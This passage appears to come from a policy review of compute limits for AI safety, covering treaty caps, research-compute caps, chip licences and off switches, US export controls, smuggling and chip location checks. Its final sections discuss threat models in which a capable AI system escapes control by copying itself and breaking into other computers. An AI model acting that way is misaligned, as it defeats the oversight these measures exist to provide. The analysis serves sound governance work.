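The 1.5 per cent of AI chips that inspectors miss would amount to 15,000 for every million H100s in a country. At 40 per cent use, those chips would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a little over six months. One run would not be enough to overtake the rest of the world, however. The AI Futures Project estimates from its own forecasting model that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly make AI more capable. The treaty's aims would have to be met within that time.

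To handle an open breach of the agreement, Plan A relies on what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Governments would place or build large data centres so that other governments could disable them if the deal collapsed. A country that left the deal would lose much of the computing power it hoped to exploit. Governments would prepare this response in advance, whereas under the MIRI draft they would have to organise one after a breach.

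People could keep using existing models under the cap, and everyone in the world would get access to new ones as it rose. A malicious actor would face more supervision in the monitored data centres, but could still run a small open-weight model at home.

Critics of Plan A have focused on its politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement consists only of transparency. It argues that once inspectors discover a risky training method, countries bargain and threaten, and ban the method only if enough powerful states want a ban. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author argued that even openness plus the threat to destroy chips would be a significant improvement on the present. The reply is reasonable, but in it the author concedes that Plan A has no fixed rule for deciding what to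 allow.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that an American president could not simply reorganise the industry, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts protect property, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. The Plan A scenario avoids much of this problem by assuming that the United States acts with unusual foresight and good judgement while other countries behave as they normally would. The scenario is therefore useful for testing whether China might agree, but much less useful for estimating whether Washington would.

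### A limit on research use

On 18 November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a less demanding cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). AI companies could keep all their chips and use most of them to serve customers, but they would have to reduce the share used for capabilities research, which means experimenting with new methods, producing training data, and training better models.

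Companies would log every job on their chips, with the hours it took and who ran it. They would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgement. Then they would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an imaginary company:

| Use of the company's compute | Before | After |
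|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

When a company trains on its customers' conversations, the compute used to produce those conversations also counts as capabilities work, which brings the two totals to 66 and 20 per cent.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to arrange something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

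One weakness of capping research's share of compute is that the amount allowed grows with the company's total. Lowering the share from 66 to 15 per cent cuts research compute to less than a quarter, but a company that then obtains 4.4 times as many chips has as much research compute as before. The cap also doesn't prevent large training runs. Fifteen per cent of Anthropic's estimated compute in December 2025 would be 180,000 H100-equivalents, enough at 40 per cent use for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 16 days. MIRI's ceiling would forbid even a run a hundredth of that size.

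The proposal wouldn't restrict existing models. In the example, the compute for serving customers rises more than two and a half times, so both ordinary users and people planning harm would probably get faster or cheaper service. Screening for misuse grows by about the same proportion. Any protection the cap gives against misuse comes from delaying more capable models.

A company under commercial pressure will want to label its capabilities research as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that covers too much over one that covers too little, because labelling a harmless project as capabilities work does less damage than missing a dangerous one. They would ignore activities that use very little compute. They note that the simplest safe definition would count everything an AI company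 does, but this would give the company no reason to move chips to safety research or serving customers.

Auditing raises similar problems. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a public report every two weeks describing perhaps 30 projects that the company says are not capabilities work. The auditor would pick these at random, favouring larger projects. Companies could still do capabilities research on somebody else's chips, or misclassify research done on their own chips. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities work could be using 21 per cent.

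They want companies to publish the reports under California's Senate Bill 53 at first, and later in financial statements or another form that carries real legal liability. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any plan to slow AI without switching the chips off needs audited reports like these. Otherwise, a company could follow the rules on most of its chips and break them on the rest.

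Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers to restrict companies' internal use of their newest models. AI systems already do part of the research used to build their successors, so a company limited to a model several months old should progress more slowly. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) tentatively rates a cap on research compute as equally good or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while delaying internal use has more effect later, once AI does most of the research. Politics aside, the post recommends using both.

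SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would limit research use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The bill would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in a year. From April 2027, they could use only a percentage of their compute for that research and would have to wait before using a new model to automate it. The bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting period blank. For each violation and each day, fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

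Even the cap's supporters see serious gaps in it. Models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP are exempt, so a company might do its research with smaller models, which improve quickly. The company could also leave some of the research to start-ups. Independent checks of the compute figures would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap starts.

More broadly, Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that many people in Washington and San Francisco like the idea of "pacing" AI, but few agree on what it would involve, and the available mechanisms all have flaws that are hard to defend. Leicht still expects governments to try pacing and would prefer that they have a worked-out method ready. The Californian bill illustrates the problem by leaving its two most important numbers for later negotiation.

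It may also be better to take compute for safety research from customers than from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, if unrestrained development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the risk to 51 per cent. A starting risk of 25 per cent falls to 14 per cent. Also cutting capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point, even under the best such rule Gan tested.

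This appears to count against Larsen and Dean, who would take chips from capabilities research and give most of them to customers. But the regulator in Gan's model also limits how long any new ability may be delayed, so a slowdown can do little to help. Gan also assumes that more compute for safety research produces more safety. If safety depends mainly on giving researchers time to think or institutions time to adapt, a delay would help more than Gan estimates.

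### Slowing the chips themselves

A more radical idea is to ban faster parallel processors. A parallel processor applies one instruction to many numbers at once (SIMD, or "single instruction, multiple data"). AI depends on this, as do video games and cryptocurrency mining. The ban would be narrower than what Anthony Berglas wanted, which was to stop all computers from getting faster, because it would aim to spare the processors that run most office and household software.

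The proposal relies on a comparison with nuclear material, which Berglas had also made. Research took less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget, while producing uranium and plutonium required an industry about as large as carmaking was then. In AI, even if 99 per cent of researchers agreed to be careful, the remaining one per cent could go ahead, but they would still need chips from a supply chain that employs hundreds of thousands of people and spans many countries.

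The proposal was mainly meant to give officials an option if they decided to act, and it did not specify a maximum speed, an inspection system or a penalty. A law could, for example, ban factories from making chips faster than an H100. Inspectors would test new designs and visit the factories.

The main difficulty with capping chip speed is that buyers can use more chips. If speed were frozen at the level of the H100, several companies could still do training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Further growth would be more expensive, since ten times the computing power would need ten times as many chips and far more electricity. To limit total computing power, governments would also have to limit the number of chips.

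Deciding which chips to ban is also hard. Scher and colleagues found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they wrote their treaty to measure a cluster's combined computing power. A speed limit for individual chips would still require such a line, and would affect people who buy graphics processors for games.

Some people want to go further and dismantle the chip supply chain. Governments would stop production of advanced lithography machines, shut down the existing ones, and perhaps destroy many of the chips already in use. Supporters think a ban on rebuilding chip factories would be easier to enforce than limits on research because the factories are so large. One Plan A author considers this plausibly as good as Plan A, but worries about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 processors would have little advantage in a world full of monitored data centres, but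 might have a decisive one if everyone else had given up their chips.

A speed limit alone would not affect existing models or the chips that run them. A ban on chipmaking equipment would reduce access gradually, as old chips failed and nobody could replace them. Destroying chips would immediately affect every user, including hospitals, small businesses and any criminals.

### Limits that reach finished models

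Aguirre would use controls built into chips to restrict running AI models as well as training them. Many phones already have security hardware that accepts only approved software and makes a stolen phone useless. AI chips could use the same techniques.

A chip could report its location and shut down if somebody moved it to a forbidden place. It could hold a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. A regulator could also license a chip for a certain number of operations, and the chip would stop after using them up. A licence for 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, for instance, would last one H100 about a day at 40 per cent use. If a model began to behave dangerously, the regulator could switch it off within a day by refusing the next licence. Aguirre also suggests limiting how fast a model may run.

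These controls could interrupt a malicious user or an uncontrolled AI system using an existing model, which the ceiling on training runs and the cap on research cannot do. They would not work on older chips that lack the necessary hardware, and regulators would have to decide which uses deserve a licence. If Scher and colleagues are right that the controls need two to five years of development, governments could not rely on them soon.

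### When to relax a cap

MIRI's researchers would keep their proposed cap until the dangers that justify it have passed. They suggest possible conditions for lifting it: a years-long record of solving alignment problems, wide agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. Political leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. Meeting these conditions could take decades. The researchers think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but they would not rely on it.

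The voting rules also favour keeping the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for thirty days. Any lasting change would need the approval of both the United States and China, so if the two disagreed about whether AI had become safe, the limits would stay the same.

Plan A's supporters think a halt without an end date would fail. The last American–Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years by Astral Codex Ten's count. Hidden projects and better technology would weaken the limits, and the world would wait longer for AI's help against pandemics or war. Plan A therefore sets a timetable in which governments raise the ceiling in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people. They use those systems,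 under guard, to work on alignment, and go further only once they are very sure of the results, perhaps around 2040.

The case for a timetable for raising the cap is strongest if treaties usually collapse, because a cap that fails after twenty years could be followed by a sudden race. But a timetable can also push governments to raise the cap before they understand the systems it already allows. MIRI's researchers consider a long pause easier to correct, since leaders who prepare for a pause of decades can still end it early.

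*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a more flexible approach for American regulators. Companies would, for example, have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Regulators would measure the abilities of the best models and adjust the shares accordingly.

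Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a system in which outside experts estimate the risk from each company, and the government allows faster progress wherever the risk stays below a fixed limit, such as a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company exactly at that limit would run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year, so a real rule would presumably have to be far stricter. They also warn that such estimates are subjective, and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them. They would start with the limits on compute, which auditors can check with less judgement.

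## Export controls and chip tracking: limiting who gets the chips

An export control changes who may own AI chips without reducing how many exist. If the United States refuses a licence for 10,000 chips bound for Shanghai, Nvidia can sell them in Texas instead. A cap on production or on training runs would restrict both buyers. An export control can therefore weaken a hostile government or a rival developer, but it does little about an AI system that escapes control in an American data centre, and that data centre may end up with more chips.

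### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia responded with versions for Chinese customers that exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the limits. A year later BIS tightened the limits with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rules also required a licence for exports to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated.

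In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and controlled exports of the parameters of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

That announcement caused confusion about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement to a different part of the regulations, and companies asked BIS whether the requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published guidance confirming that it did. *US closes loophole* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a report that Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad had by then acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Quartz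 (2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson as saying that the guidance clarified requirements in place since 2023. If so, many of those purchases may have been illegal, but the rule can't have restrained exporters much during the year they misunderstood it.

### Which chips China may buy

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and BIS set the conditions the next month in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

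The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has faster memory, falls within both limits, as does AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not; the B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000. BIS reviews applications for chips within the limits case by case, but presumes it will refuse applications for faster ones.

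An exporter applying under the new policy must meet several conditions:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must check its own customers' identities and keep barred parties, such as those on American blacklists, from using the chips remotely.
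- The exporter must list remote users who are based in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company is.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

The volume limit rises with American sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Working together at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. The limit keeps China's supply of these chips smaller than America's, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from training a model as large as the biggest of 2025.

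The customer checks depend heavily on the buyer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule accounts for Chinese cloud companies renting out the chips, and makes the importer responsible for keeping barred users off them. BIS will routinely confirm relevant parts of what applicants certify under the rule. But the laboratory test only shows what a chip can do, and American officials have few ways to find out who is using it in China a year later.

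The January policy also treats a company differently depending on where it wants the chips. BIS may individually consider a Chinese company's application to ship H200s from the United States to its data centre in China, but by default it refuses if the company wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

### Renting chips in another country

For years, Chinese companies could use chips without importing them. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a company in Beijing could legally rent thousands of chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought.

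BIS narrowed this exception in November 2026 with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule has been legally binding since its publication on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it. News reports differed on whether the rule was final and how much it covered, but its text is clear on both points.

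The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or a group of countries under American arms embargoes, including China. In export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask. The rule does not ban renting, and BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

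According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. It also applies if a data centre bought its chips to serve other customers and later switches to Chinese customers. Operators already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports.

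The limit would stop frontier training but still allow many other uses. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need ten years for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but only 38 days for one of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. That treaty would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, while the size BIS considers significant is about 47 times as large. A customer might also rent just under the limit at several unconnected data centres. Spreading one training run across them would be slow and awkward, but running separate copies of a finished model would be easy.

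BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. An operator relying on the exemption must therefore know what its customers use the chips for as well as who they are, but from outside, a chip ranking videos looks much like one training a language model.

To limit smuggling, the same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule does not ban data centers in other countries, although President Trump described a much broader policy on 20 November, saying "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries," according to EconoTimes'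 *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

It also makes it harder for foreign chip designers to order AI processors under a false description. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they have specific grounds not to, and BIS has now reduced those grounds for designers in restricted countries. The presumption followed a serious failure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that reached Huawei through intermediaries.

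### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers want to put some of these controls into law, where a president could not relax them alone. In July they moved to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) confirms that all three are in it.

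| Bill | What it would do | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over chip exports; bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track the location of advanced AI chips | In the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | In the defence bill, not yet law |
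| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department power to stop Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad | The House passed it in January 2026; not among the three in the defence bill |

The descriptions come mainly from *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026). The 18-month bar is from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and the January vote is from *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days.

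The November rule makes the Remote Access Security Act less urgent but not redundant. BIS can currently control renting only indirectly, by attaching conditions to the supply and use of chips. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access itself, which could matter if a data centre owner challenged the rule in court. Of the four bills, the MATCH Act probably matters most to the argument about limiting compute, because it would slow China's own chip production as well as its imports. It would also be the hardest to carry out, since ASML and other important suppliers are outside the United States.

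### How many chips get through

Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a third country, lie about who will use them, and forward them to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced the best-known estimate of the total in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Such estimates rely largely on reported deals, sellers' accounts and court cases, so anyone estimating the total must guess how much of the trade stays hidden.

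The estimate is uncertain enough to change its implications. If every smuggled chip were as fast as an H100 and they all worked together at 40 per cent use, 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, while 140,000 would need three weeks. In reality, the chips went to many buyers. The median estimate is only about 8 per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025.

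The *Financial Times* used contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of Nvidia processors that reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in spring 2025. At $50,000 each, that would be about 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at the same rate. This is a minimum from one investigation, and it falls well within Grunewald and Fist's range.

Smuggling is one way around the controls, but perhaps not the largest. The reported purchases by Chinese-owned subsidiaries also run to hundreds of thousands of chips. Legal sales may exceed both. According to EconoTimes, American records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, over six times the median smuggling estimate for 2024. Some of the approved chips may not be delivered, and they may be slower than the smuggled ones. Even so, Washington's licensing decisions may now affect China's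 supply of computing power more than its success in catching smugglers does.

### Megaspeed and the difficulty of enforcement

The American government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company and former Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips, and the case has become the main public test of enforcement. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after finding signs that chips might have been diverted, and requested Nvidia's records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

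The case opened sometime in 2024, between five and eighteen months before that inspection. An AI company could finish several large training runs in that time. Nvidia could stop new sales at once, but neither Nvidia nor BIS could recover the chips it had already sold. Agents had to travel to Singapore to look for them.

The rental exception also mattered in this case because, under BIS's long-standing interpretation of the export rules, a Singapore company that bought chips legally and kept them in South-East Asia would not have committed a violation merely by renting them to Chinese customers. Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been a violation. Investigators had to trace the hardware, because showing that Chinese companies benefited was not enough to establish a violation. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule contains debatable claims about whether past rentals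 were legal, so lawyers may continue to argue about this.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to Reuters. American authorities suspect the former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Democrats on two House committees asked the Commerce Department whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether officials had halted the inquiry. In its public statement, the Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

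### The effect on Chinese developers

Chinese companies want more advanced chips than they can get. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million, and that Nvidia had imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. Huawei, with 3 per cent of shipments, is far too small to replace Nvidia.

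The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into a single index of ability and compared when American and Chinese models first reached each level. It found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In a letter of 12 November, a group of senators cited estimates of six to nine months.

Those figures don't show how much the controls have delayed China, because American companies also started earlier and spent more, and Chinese developers learned from published American research. Nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the controls, so the controls could account for most of the gap or very little of it. A good team could still do a lot with restricted hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower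 communication between chips.

The controls may also limit how widely Chinese companies can offer AI more than they limit the quality of their best model. A developer can reserve its scarce chips for one large training run and still lack enough to serve hundreds of millions of users or run thousands of research experiments. This shortage will matter more if AI systems do a growing share of AI research. It would also give Chinese companies a reason to publish their models, since users who download a model supply their own chips.

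### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act would help investigators by making chips report their location. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describe one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). It works without satellite positioning, which users can fake and which often fails indoors:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key in each chip.
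2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server measures the delay and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply *t* milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most about 100 × *t* kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within roughly 500 kilometres. The southern tip of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 20 milliseconds to answer.

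A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply to a nearby trusted server is good evidence that the chip is where its owner claims. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can delay an honest one. A smuggler could try to extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the server, or could disconnect the chip, though that would tell the authorities which chips to look for.

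Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for checking chips' locations, starting with its Blackwell chips. An optional tool helps honest data centres keep track of their equipment but does little to catch smugglers, who won't install it. The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in 2025 would have made location checks compulsory for exported chips within 180 days. That deadline is plausible for software that uses keys already in the chips, though such software would leave millions of older chips unmonitored.

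Controls that restrict what a chip does, such as Aguirre's expiring licences, are probably still years from use. Nvidia opposes any remote off switch. It argued in 2025 that hackers could exploit one and that it would damage trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had summoned the company that summer over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip, but Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Buyers who distrust American chips have more reason to choose Huawei's, and the US government would then lose some of its influence over them.

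A location check also can't identify who is using a chip. It would show that a server had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but not that a customer in Shenzhen was renting one in Singapore.

### Keeping chips from terrorists

Most official arguments for export controls concern rival states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a case based on "nonproliferation", the part of its strategy meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

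One argument for limiting who gets the chips is that threats don't reliably deter terrorists. A government that considers releasing a virus has to fear retaliation, but a terrorist group may have no territory to lose, and some of its members may want to die. If advanced AI gives such a group the skills of an expert virologist, governments have to deny it the means to attack, as they already do with the fissile material for nuclear weapons, the ingredients of chemical weapons, and dangerous pathogens. Rivals can cooperate on this, since the United States and China would both suffer in a pandemic. The Soviet Union and the United States worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons throughout much of the Cold War.

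Hendrycks and his co-authors apply this in three ways. They argue that governments should track advanced chips by licensing sales, recording resales, inspecting data centres and building location checks into the hardware. They also argue that AI companies should protect their models' parameters from theft, and train and monitor the models so that users can't get help with weapons.

The comparison with fissile material is weakest for chips. A bomb needs a minimum quantity of uranium or plutonium, but a group with a tiny fraction of the chips used to train a model can still run the finished model. Tracking chips would help prevent terrorists from training their own frontier model, but they would find it much easier to download one, steal one or misuse a commercial service. The nonproliferation argument therefore depends more on protecting parameters and screening users than on tracking chips.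 The nonproliferation strategy includes all three measures, so this is an objection only to relying on chip controls alone.

The present American rules were not designed for small groups in any case:

| Who wants the chips | Buying advanced chips | Renting them outside China |
|---|---|---|
| A company in China | Case by case for H200-class chips; refusal presumed for faster ones | Data centre needs a licence above about 760 H100s |
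| Its subsidiary in Malaysia | Refusal presumed | Same limit |
| A Malaysian company | Licence required since November 2026 | No limit under the November rule |
| An American company in Malaysia | No licence under the five-country rule if the exporter files reports | No limit under the November rule |
| A small criminal group in France | No licence unless the seller knows of a barred user or use | No limit under the November rule |

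American blacklists bar many named terrorists and weapons traders, but a new group won't be on them, and an established one can use a front company. The January rule requires Chinese importers to check who rents their H200s, but doesn't require the same of cloud companies in France or the United States.

The controls mainly affect large Chinese technology companies, and through them the Chinese state. They also affect North Korea, Iran and Russia, although a government that wants a few hundred chips for hacking has a much better chance of smuggling them than a company that wants 100,000. BIS justifies the November rule partly by the danger that such states will misuse AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. These governments have their own scientists, budgets and intelligence agencies.

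Export controls could still affect small groups indirectly. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the parameters of many of their models, so slowing these developers may also delay criminals' access to more capable models. At most, the controls could have delayed a Chinese open-weight model of a given ability by the full six-to-nine-month gap, and an American company could cancel that delay by releasing an equally capable open-weight model first.

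## The argument that limits would restrict people more than AI systems

Most people who want to limit compute are trying to prevent loss of control. Another argument for limits starts from misuse. People who plan to do harm have to get chips from somewhere, whereas a very capable AI system might need few chips or break into computers that belong to someone else. The argument has four premises:

1. Serious misuse of AI will come before serious loss of control.
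2. Malicious people depend on chips they must buy, rent or steal, so limits on compute reach them.
3. A very capable AI system could make do with less compute, by finding better methods or taking over other machines, so limits reach it less.
4. The protection is worth what the limits cost.

Different writers defend different premises of the argument, usually to support other conclusions, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole argument to any of them.

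### Who holds each premise

Dario Amodei presented a version of the first premise to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said that bias and misinformation were immediate risks, that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years, and that AI systems acting on their own were a longer-term threat. On that schedule, large-scale misuse would become possible in 2025 or 2026.

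An older idea supports part of this premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky half-jokingly proposed a "Moore's law of mad science", which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. A later essay, *open problems in the law of mad science*, replaces his figures with unknowns and guesses that the rate depends mostly on economic growth. The essay acknowledges that the law is vague. Even if the law is true, it implies only that more and more people will be able to cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't predict when an AI system might cause one by itself.

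Gwern Branwen suggested something like the second premise in 2012, while defending the essay on slowing Moore's law. Branwen thought cheap, widespread computing power encouraged bioterrorism. If researchers had to use closely supervised supercomputers instead, a rogue scientist could no longer do the work on a laptop. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same premise when they argue for keeping AI chips from terrorists.

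They treat loss of control as a separate threat and rely partly on deterrence to prevent it. If one state's reckless project endangers the others, those states can threaten to sabotage it, for instance by attacking its data centres. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the third premise, because sabotaging data centres would achieve little if a dangerous AI system could do without them.

The third premise has its clearest support in an older survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), which describes how a conceptual breakthrough could let AGI run on far less hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy also argue that extra resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI that pursued its goals efficiently would tend to copy itself and break into other machines. It might be expensive to develop but cheap to copy. Compute still matters in their argument, because a system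 would have no reason to take over other people's computers unless it could use the extra processing power.

Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that any compute that a limit misses becomes more powerful as algorithms improve. This supports the third premise but also weakens the second, because people can use better algorithms too. Better algorithms would favour AI systems over people only if an AI system found algorithms that people don't have, or put new ones to use much faster than people do.

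Branwen was not convinced of the fourth premise, because slower economic growth could do terrible harm. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development quite a lot, even though this would delay its benefits. But Carlsmith worries that in practice restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

### Two conclusions from the same premises

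If limits do restrict people more than AI systems, one person might conclude that governments should adopt them to protect against misuse. Another might conclude that limits fail against the danger their advocates fear most, so MIRI and the AI Futures Project are relying on the wrong tool. Both conclusions are consistent with the second and third premises, and the same person could accept both.

The case for limits as protection against misuse needs only the second and fourth premises. The first makes the case more urgent. The third doesn't support it, and if the third were false, limits would be more valuable because they would reduce both dangers. People who use the third premise to argue for limits therefore weaken their own case, unless they only want to explain why preventing misuse should be the main reason for limits.

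The comparison also doesn't measure how large either effect is. A limit that stopped one malicious group in fifty and one uncontrolled AI system in two hundred would restrict people four times as much as AI systems but would protect almost nobody.

If the third premise is true, limiting compute carries a further risk. A government that limits compute might believe it has dealt with loss of control and spend less on other precautions. If the limit does little against an uncontrolled system, the government could end up less safe than before.

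### The opposite view

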